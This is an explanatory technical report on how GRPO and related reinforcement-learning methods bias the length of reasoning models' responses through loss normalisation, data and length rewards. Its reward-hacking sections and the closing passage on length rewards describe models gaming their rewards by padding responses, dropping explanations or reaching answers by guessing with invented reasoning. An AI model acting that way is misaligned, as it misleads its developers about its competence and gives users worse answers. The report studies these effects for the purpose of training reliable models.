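# Length rewards and bias in the reinforcement-learning tuning of reasoning models

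## How GRPO trains a reasoning model, and where length and bias enter

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Like other language models, it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the question and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches its token limit. The complete output for one question is called a response. It consists of a reasoning chain, which is all the text before the final answer, and the answer. Longer chains take more computing time, but they give the model room to try an approach, check it and start again.

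Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop, in which the model generates text for a set of prompts, a scorer rates each piece, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights accordingly. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a fixed rule, and its score is then called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a typical scheme. A mathematics response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code had to pass a set of test cases. The company left out mathematical proofs because no simple rule can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. It also added an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags, but no part of the scheme checked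 the quality of that reasoning.

### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The "policy" is the model being trained. The standard method before GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network about the same size as the model to estimate, from a partial response, how much reward the full response will earn. This is hard to estimate for long reasoning chains because the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second network and compares each response with other responses to the same question.

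A step begins with sampling. For each question the model writes a group of G responses: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the later DeepSeek-R1 work. The scorer gives response number i a reward r<sub>i</sub>. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

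If 2 of the 8 responses in a group are correct, and correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only 1 of the 8 were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because a correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning. A bonus that all eight responses earn equally also has no effect, because subtracting the mean cancels it.

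Every token in a response receives the same advantage. In a correct response, the tokens in the decisive step and those in a pointless detour all get +1.73.

The update then changes the weights so as to raise this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_G}{G}\right]$$

$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

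$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

The symbols are these:

- θ stands for the model's weights, and 𝔼 for the average over training questions q and the groups sampled for them.
- S<sub>i</sub> is what response number i adds to the objective, averaged over its tokens.
- o<sub>i</sub> is the i-th response and |o<sub>i</sub>| its length in tokens; o<sub>i,t</sub> is its t-th token and o<sub>i,<t</sub> everything before that token.
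- π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the current model gives to a token, and π<sub>old</sub> the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the group.
- ρ<sub>i,t</sub> is the ratio of those two probabilities. It starts at 1 and moves as training changes the weights.
- ε sets how far the ratio may move before the clip takes effect.
- D<sub>i,t</sub> measures how far the current model has drifted from a fixed reference model at that token, and β sets the price of drifting.

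Clipping helps keep the model from overreacting to one batch. If ε is 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in a correct response once the token is 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling time. For a wrong response, it stops rewarding decreases after a 20 per cent fall. The effect of clipping depends on how many updates the trainers make after each round of sampling. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so the ratio stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. For R1, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model differed from the one that had generated the responses. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, the company set ε to 10, which let the ratio reach 11 before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further. The company warned in its report that lower values cut off the learning signal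 for many tokens and that higher ones can make training unstable.

The drift term estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If x is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, then D = x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. For R1-Zero, the experiment described below, DeepSeek lowered β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model drift much further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set β to zero. They argue that the term exists to keep a model in the region where a learned scorer is accurate, and that a fixed rule doesn't need this because its accuracy doesn't depend on how far the model has drifted.

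The objective above, from *DeepSeekMath*, divides each response's contribution by its length |o<sub>i</sub>|. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses the probability of the whole response and has no such division. We therefore can't tell from the published formulas alone whether DeepSeek's best-known training run used the division. This matters because some researchers blame it for part of that run's most famous result.

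### R1-Zero's growing responses

That run produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 report. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had received only its initial training on text, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The average response also grew steadily longer, although no term in the reward favoured longer responses.

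The team interpreted the growth as the model learning to reason, writing that it "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". As evidence, they counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one response printed in the paper, the model stops partway through its algebra, writes of an "aha moment" and starts again.

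This persuaded people because accuracy and length rose together, and the reflective passages look like what a careful student does. At step 8,200, in something close to an experiment, the team doubled the cap on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The higher cap evidently helped, though perhaps partly because responses that used to hit the cap before reaching an answer could now finish and be rewarded. The word counts are weaker evidence, because longer responses contain more of most words and the spike in "wait" falls close to the change of cap.

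Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting model before reinforcement learning, on 500 competition-style mathematics questions and found that it already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent. When they gave R1-Zero the same questions, more self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They argued that the growth in response length may come partly from the GRPO objective. R1-Zero's gain of 62 percentage points on AIME is still strong evidence that it learned, but growing length alone is poor evidence of better reasoning.

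### Three places where length and bias can enter

The most obvious way for length to enter training is through the reward. A developer can add a length reward, which favours longer responses, or a length penalty, which favours shorter ones. Length can also affect the reward without an explicit length term. In PPO, the drift penalty is usually part of the reward and applies at every token, so a long response can accumulate a larger penalty than a short one. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may hold length down. GRPO avoids the problem by moving the drift term out of the reward and into the loss, which the optimiser minimises (the objective above with its sign reversed).

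GRPO's loss formula can shift response length even when the reward depends only on correctness. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that dividing by response length gives each token of a short response more weight than each token of a long one, which favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Many other variants have followed. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, presents three of the best known, including Dr. GRPO, as repairs that change a term or two of GRPO's formula, so the exact terms of the original are still worth knowing.

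The training data is the third place where length and bias enter. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which trained models that handle images as well as text, found that when the training questions get harder, the model gets more of them wrong, and the length division then favours longer responses until the model can solve most of the questions. In that case, the data and the formula together produce the growth in length. Data can also reward a model for skipping the reasoning. If 80 per cent of the questions in a yes-or-no training set have the answer "yes", a model that always writes "yes" earns an average reward of 0.8.

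The word "bias" means different things when applied to the loss formula, the data and the scorer, and the literature rarely distinguishes them. In the loss formula, it has its statistical meaning: the update differs systematically from the one the reward alone would produce. This report uses "normalisation bias" for the kind caused by dividing by response length or by the spread of rewards. In the data, bias is a regularity, such as the surplus of "yes" answers, that lets a model earn reward without reasoning. In a scorer, it is a preference for some feature, such as length or a confident tone, beyond the quality being scored. Each kind needs a different remedy, because rewriting the loss does not correct an unbalanced set of questions, and balancing the questions does not remove a scorer's preference for long answers.

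### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The survey defines reward hacking more strictly, requiring the true objective to get worse while the score goes up. The looser definition above is more useful for questions of length, because padding an answer often doesn't change its quality.

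DeepSeek encountered the strict kind while training R1 with a learned scorer for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising as performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. It restricted such preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final training stage and did not use learned scorers for reasoning tasks at all.

Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning. In the worked example above, 2 of the 8 responses were correct, which is the average result of blind guessing on a question with four options. If those two were guesses, every token in them, including the invented reasoning, would still receive the full advantage of +1.73.

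Wordiness predates reasoning models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model using a reward model built from human preferences between answers to open-ended questions. The language model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. OpenAI attributed early ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because those answers looked more comprehensive.

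## How dividing by response length and reward spread biases the update

Calling GRPO's loss biased presupposes an unbiased update to compare it with. Liu and colleagues derive one from the aim of training, which is to raise the average reward. The weights should then move along the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

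Here r is the reward of response o, b is a baseline, and the last factor is the direction in weight space that most quickly raises the log-probability of token t. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and every token enters that sum with the same weight, r − b. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. Liu and colleagues use the group's average reward. (That average includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of (G − 1)/G without turning it.)

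Nothing in this formula divides by the response's length or by the spread of rewards. GRPO does both.

### The division by length

In the earlier group of eight, the two correct responses have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. GRPO averages over each response's tokens, so each token in a wrong response gets −0.58/100 = −0.0058 if the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000. Each token in a correct response gets +0.0173 at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000. This produces the bias towards short correct responses and long wrong ones that Liu and colleagues describe.

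Dividing by response length affects whether a model learns to stop or continue once its answer is certain to be right or wrong. Suppose that after 100 tokens the model has made an error from which it will not recover. It can give a wrong answer there or continue for another 900 tokens and then give one, and the reward is 0 either way. Without the division, the policy gradient gives the token that stops and the token that continues equal negative weights, and over many samples their effects cancel because the probabilities at any position must add up to one. With the division, the weight is −0.0058 for stopping and −0.00058 for continuing, so continuing becomes more likely. The reverse happens once the model has safely reached the right answer, because stopping then gains ten times as much as continuing.

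This drift does not occur if long and short responses succeed equally often. The average advantage is then zero on both branches, and dividing it by 100 or by 1,000 still gives zero. The bias therefore depends on how length correlates with correctness.

In practice, wrong responses are often longer than correct ones. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. On 500 competition-style mathematics questions, its correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. The policy gradient would push such a model towards shorter responses. GRPO's division by response length weakens that push, because a token in a typical wrong response has less than a third of the weight of one in a typical correct response, for the same size of advantage.

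Dividing by response length can also shorten responses. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find many objects in crowded images, so a longer response generally lists more objects. At the start of training, shorter responses were more likely to have a positive advantage, and the paper argues that the extra weight on their tokens pushed the model towards naming fewer objects.

### The division by the spread of rewards

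Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each question counts. When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks towards zero as the question becomes very easy or very hard, so the division enlarges the advantages most at the two extremes. Adding up the sizes of all eight advantages gives the total push from one question:

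| Correct responses out of 8 | Standard deviation | Total push without the division | Total push with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 5.29 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 3.00 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 8.00 |

Dividing by the reward spread gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than the policy gradient would, though still less than evenly split ones. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. A question that the model gets right once in eight tries has 44 per cent of the weight of an evenly split one without the division, and 66 per cent with it. In a group of 64 responses with only one correct, the figures are 6 and 25 per cent.

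Dividing by the reward spread uses the same divisor for every response in a group, so it doesn't directly favour long or short responses. It can affect length indirectly by giving more weight to hard questions that draw long responses, or by magnifying a length term in the reward.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is weaker than the case against dividing by length. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends it as a kind of adaptive gradient that fits the size of each step to the local curvature of the objective. *Clipping Bottleneck* (2026) replaced the normalised advantages with raw rewards of +1 and −1 in a test on AIME 2024. Peak accuracy was about 38 per cent, against 37 per cent for the unmodified method, but it came at step 280 instead of step 140. The test also removed the subtraction of the mean, so the delay may not come from removing the division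 by the standard deviation.

Removing the division by the standard deviation did more damage when the reward had several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO averaged 30.18 per cent accuracy and used the right format 76.33 per cent of the time. Without the division, accuracy was similar, at 29.26 per cent, but the model never used the right format, which it had done 4.74 per cent of the time before training.

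### Dr. GRPO on mathematics

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes both divisions. Its advantage is simply r<sub>i</sub> − mean, and it divides each response's summed token terms by a fixed constant C, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde{A}_i\big), \qquad \tilde{A}_i = r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

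If C is 1,000, every token in every wrong response in the example gets −0.25/1,000 = −0.00025, regardless of the response's length. C affects only the overall size of the update.

Liu and colleagues also found division by response length in code for PPO, whose published objective sums over tokens without it. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divided by length, and some of this code predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where every training sequence fills a context of the same length and dividing by that length is harmless. Two of the replications in which other teams saw responses grow under PPO used code that divided by length, so they don't show that responses grow without the division.

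In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, on questions from the MATH dataset of school competition problems. They compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks. The two methods earned similar rewards, but under GRPO responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. The clearest difference on the benchmarks was that wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, as the per-token arithmetic predicts.

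Length still rose with reward under Dr. GRPO. Normalisation bias can't have caused this growth, and the natural explanation is that longer reasoning finds more correct answers. A second comparison, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra pretraining on mathematics, gave a similar result. Accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth in length.

These are small models, and the comparison removes both divisions together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024, then the best result at that size, in 27 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. That figure depends on the whole recipe, including a starting model that was already strong at mathematics. Researchers have since applied Dr. GRPO to medical images and hospital billing codes. *A First-Principles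 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that removing the divisions reduces bias but makes the gradient vary more from one sample to the next.

### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization), which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different fix. It adds up the token terms of all the responses in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens, so every token has the same weight before its advantage is applied. *HISPO* (2026) points out that responses of above-average length contribute more to the update than they do in GRPO, and shorter ones contribute less.

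GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from Zheng and colleagues in the same year, keeps the length division in a less visible place, and a later correction called LUSPO takes it out again. The rules compare as follows, leaving clipping aside:

| Method | What divides a response's summed token terms | Divides by reward spread? | Weight of a token in a 1,000-token response, compared with a 100-token one |
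|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | the response's own length | yes | one tenth |
| DAPO | all tokens in the group | yes | equal |
| Dr. GRPO | a fixed constant | no | equal |
| GSPO | the response's own length | yes | one tenth |
| LUSPO | nothing that depends on length | yes | equal |

DAPO's rule also differs slightly from the policy gradient. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which varies between groups, so each token counts for less when the group's responses are long overall.

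Practitioners disagree about which rule is biased. *What Broke & Why* gives the opposite advice to Liu and colleagues, warning that averaging over all tokens "quietly rewards length independent of correctness" and recommending GRPO's rule to fix this. Long responses do dominate an average over all tokens. With equal advantages, a 1,000-token response has ten times the total weight of a 100-token one. But a long wrong response is also discouraged ten times as strongly. The net push is towards length only if long responses are correct more often, and in that case the reward itself favours them.

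In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) criticise DAPO's rule of weighting every token equally. GRPO's positive and negative pushes within a group are equal in total, but under DAPO's rule their ratio depends on the average lengths of correct and wrong responses. If wrong responses average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the push away from wrong responses is twice as strong as the push towards correct ones. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrong responses were consistently longer, and the loss drifted far above zero under DAPO's rule but stayed close to zero under GRPO's.

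Huang and colleagues also call this imbalance a bias, but it is better understood as a source of instability. It isn't a bias in the statistical sense, because the policy gradient itself has the same imbalance, as does Dr. GRPO. To correct it, Huang and colleagues average over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong responses, then weight the two averages by the number of responses in each set. This restores GRPO's balance between correct and wrong responses without giving every response in a set equal weight.

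### Why GSPO shortens responses

GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token. GSPO compares those of the whole response, scaled for length:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO multiplies it by the advantage and clips it, as GRPO does with each token's ratio. Zheng and colleagues wanted steadier training for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network and whose token ratios can fluctuate a lot. The exponent 1/|o<sub>i</sub>| becomes a factor of 1/|o<sub>i</sub>| in the gradient, so GSPO still divides by response length.

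According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, clipping strengthens this effect. When a response's GSPO ratio passes the limit, all its tokens drop out of the update. The limits are usually tighter for wrong responses than for correct ones. In the paper's runs, a wrong response dropped out once its ratio had fallen by 0.2 per cent, and a correct one once its ratio had risen by 0.25 per cent. More wrong responses than correct ones therefore drop out. This leaves less of the preference for long wrong responses to offset the preference for short correct ones, so responses get shorter.

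The paper compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, changing only the loss. GRPO lengthened the responses, while GSPO steadily shortened them. Adding DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics questions that need longer reasoning, made responses grow under GSPO as well. The choice of training questions can evidently outweigh the length bias in the loss.

LUSPO (Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization) multiplies each response's GSPO term by its length, which cancels the factor of 1/|o<sub>i</sub>|. On validation questions, average length rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 6,757 to 11,014 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy also rose, from 37.3 to 41.3 per cent on average over four mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model and from 59.2 to 76.3 per cent on AIME 2025 for the larger one. Removing a length bias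 made responses longer here, whereas Dr. GRPO made them shorter.

For these two text models, the paper reports results for GSPO and LUSPO but not GRPO. It reports all three on six image benchmarks, where the averages were much closer, at 44.0 per cent for GRPO, 43.6 for GSPO and 45.6 for LUSPO.

### The related account of PPO

Fatemi and colleagues trace long responses to negative rewards under PPO. PPO's second network predicts the reward still to come at each token. The difference between the actual reward and the last prediction, R, then spreads backwards from the end of the response. The final token receives R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.95, which *DeepSeek-R1* gives as the default in most open-source PPO code, these shares add up to at most 20R. If the network's other predictions are accurate enough to ignore,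 averaging over T tokens gives

$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With a reward of R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, because the same penalty is spread over more tokens. Fatemi and colleagues therefore conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

To test this, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 imitator on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because dividing by T gives a smaller loss for longer responses whatever caused them to grow. The argument also needs R to stay negative, even though a well-trained prediction network would learn to output −0.5 every time and R would shrink towards zero.

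The factor of 1/T comes from averaging the loss over the response, a step that Liu and colleagues found in the PPO code but not in the PPO formula. Without it, the loss in this derivation no longer depends on length. The two accounts are closer than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. They object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator of GRPO's loss, although the sum in the numerator also grows with length. That growth keeps the total weight of a response the same, but the weight of each token still falls, which is enough to bias the choice between stopping and continuing. Fatemi and colleagues' own analysis of GRPO reaches the same practical conclusion, that it encourages longer responses when the advantage is negative and usually reinforces the shorter of two correct responses more strongly.

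PPO and GRPO differ on problems that the model never solves. Under GRPO, when every response in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero, so only the drift penalty remains. When Fatemi and colleagues trained with GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses drift less. Growth in response length under GRPO must therefore come from groups with at least one correct response.

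The PPO account also predicts that training on problems the model can sometimes solve will shorten its responses. Fatemi and colleagues continued training the same small model with PPO on eight MATH problems, with no length penalty. Its average response length over four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent. Accuracy rose only on a multiple-choice science test, and fell by between 1.2 and 3.2 percentage points on the three mathematics benchmarks.

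### How much the averaging rule matters

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the length bias is strong in GSPO but has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. Before clipping, the balance is exact, since the advantages in a group sum to zero and GRPO gives each response the same total weight. But the contributions of long and short responses can still be unbalanced, as the example of the model that has already gone wrong shows. The paper doesn't measure the size of the effect in GRPO.

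Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring what the choice of rule does to accuracy. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems, changing only the averaging rule, for 500 steps with 16 responses per question. Accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks in mathematics and programming, was as follows (in per cent):

| Model and training set | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Balanced rule |
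|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

GRPO's rule ended training ahead of DAPO's in three of the four settings, by about one to three points. When the rules are compared by their best scores during training, DAPO's is ahead in three of the four. Huang and colleagues attribute this pattern to response lengths, with GRPO's rule doing badly when lengths vary widely and DAPO's when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones. Their balanced rule had the best final score in three settings, though mostly by small margins.

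The effects are larger when response lengths vary widely within a group. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's rule was unstable, and that wrong responses ran much longer than correct ones. Training the R1 imitator with the same rule was stable. Early in training, the standard deviation of response length for a given question was 110 per cent of the average length in the first model and 45 per cent in the second. Dividing by length therefore gives responses very different per-token weights in the first model and fairly similar ones in the second. This fits Liu and colleagues' account and suggests why another team might see little effect.

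A failed replication by Nohara and colleagues also suggests this. They tried a method that samples 16 responses per question and trains only on the eight shortest, which should teach the model to be brief. But responses grew longer than under DAPO's ordinary rule. They guess that the filter removed the long wrong responses, so the model never learned to avoid them. If so, penalizing long wrong responses does much to keep length down, and GRPO's division by response length weakens that penalty.

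*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's rule consistently gave longer responses than GRPO's, without necessarily improving accuracy. The paper suggests that the model writes more in order to collect a little reward at each step, but when the reward is for the final answer, every token in a response shares one advantage and no step is rewarded separately. A likelier reason is that DAPO gives full weight to the tokens in long correct responses, which GRPO underweights. If so, length would rise or fall depending on whether the long responses in the training run are mostly right or mostly wrong.

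Developers of open models haven't settled on one rule. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, averages over all tokens in the training batch and drops the standard deviation to avoid length bias and difficulty bias. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) builds on GRPO and corrects a different bias, in the estimate of the drift term. *GLM-5* (2026), on a large Chinese open-weight model, gives a loss that keeps both divisions Liu and colleagues wanted to remove, with groups of 32 responses. GLM-5's developers did this reasoning training entirely on-policy, meaning that each update used responses from the current version of the model. Clipping therefore has little to remove, which avoids the imbalance that shortened responses under GSPO, but short and long responses are still weighted differently.

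## Rewards that pay for longer reasoning chains

Loss formulas change response length as a side effect, but a developer who wants longer reasoning chains can reward length directly. The usual reason is to give the model more room to search for solutions and check its work.

There is evidence that longer chains help. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate either long or short worked solutions. On 500 competition-style mathematics questions, accuracy passed 70 per cent and was still rising with long solutions, but levelled off below 55 per cent with short ones. Reinforcement learning then added more than three points for models trained on long solutions and almost nothing for the others. However, the long and short solutions came from different teacher models, so length was not the only difference. In *An Empirical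 Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy and length rise together without rewarding length. When they applied reinforcement learning to the base model Qwen2.5-32B, its responses grew from about 500 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.1 to 37.1 per cent.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that the length of a response limits how much a model can explore. It uses the number of different ten-token sequences in a response as a rough measure of exploration, and a response of L tokens can't contain more than L of them. Long responses are also rare when a model samples freely. If the chance of ending the response is at least ε at every token, the chance of reaching L tokens is at most (1 − ε)<sup>L−1</sup>. With ε = 0.001, fewer than 0.7 per cent of responses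 reach 5,000 tokens, so training seldom has a long response to reinforce.

The mathematics is right, but it shows only that length is necessary for exploration, not that it is sufficient. A string of random words can contain as many different sequences as a careful proof. Wang, Yan and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.96 between length and their measure during training, but this is weak support because longer text nearly always contains more distinct sequences.

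A length reward can also keep reasoning chains from disappearing. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO at Meta to train models that judge whether content breaks a policy. When the reward depended on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some responses contained almost no explanation before the label. The team calls this reward hacking, which is fair if the explanations matter to users, although a short response with the right label fully satisfies the reward. The rate of factual errors also fell, largely because shorter explanations contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

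### Paying for every token

Chen and colleagues' paper is the third report of STILL, a project on reasoning models led from Renmin University of China. Like Fatemi and colleagues, they had noticed that correct responses tend to be shorter than wrong ones. They worried that reinforcement learning would pick up this pattern and favour short responses, so they tried five ways to encourage length:

| Method | What it does |
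|---|---|
| Question selection | Trains only on questions whose correct responses are longer, on average, than the wrong ones |
| Response selection | Trains only on the longest correct and the shortest wrong response, provided the correct one is longer |
| Length reward | Adds the response's length divided by the maximum length |
| Keyword reward | Adds 1/20 for each use of "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", up to 20 uses |
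| Masking | Leaves responses that hit the length limit out of training |

The length and keyword rewards come on top of a correctness score c<sub>i</sub>, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With L<sub>i</sub> for the length of response number i and A<sub>i</sub> for its number of keywords, the two formulas are

$$R^{\text{length}}_i = \frac{L_i}{L_{\max}} + c_i, \qquad R^{\text{keyword}}_i = \frac{\min(A_i,\,20)}{20} + c_i$$

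Question selection and response selection teach the model to write longer responses without including length in the reward. They do this by training it only on comparisons in which the longer response is correct. These comparisons are the minority, so both methods leave most of the generated responses unused. A response that reaches the length limit before finishing normally counts as wrong, which discourages very long responses, and masking removes this deterrent.

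Responses grew longer under all five methods. The length reward increased length the most, and masking had only a limited effect. Every method except the keyword reward hurt accuracy. As responses grew, more of them hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer responses are a consequence of better reasoning, not its cause, and that rewarding length directly invites reward hacking. They report the comparison as curves of accuracy on the training questions and don't name the model or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

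This outcome is puzzling at first, because under the length reward a correct response always beats a wrong one. A correct response scores above 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so padding can never lift a wrong answer above a right one. But reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and an average allows trade-offs. If a share p of the responses is correct and the average response takes up a fraction ℓ of the maximum length, then

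$$\text{average reward} = \ell + 2p - 1$$

A model that uses a quarter of the maximum length and gets 60 per cent of its answers right earns 0.25 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.45. One that uses three quarters and gets 45 per cent right earns 0.75 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.65. Using another tenth of the maximum length makes up for losing five percentage points of accuracy. Writing longer responses is also much easier to learn than mathematics. A model can write more on any question, and when every response in a group is wrong, their scores differ only by length.

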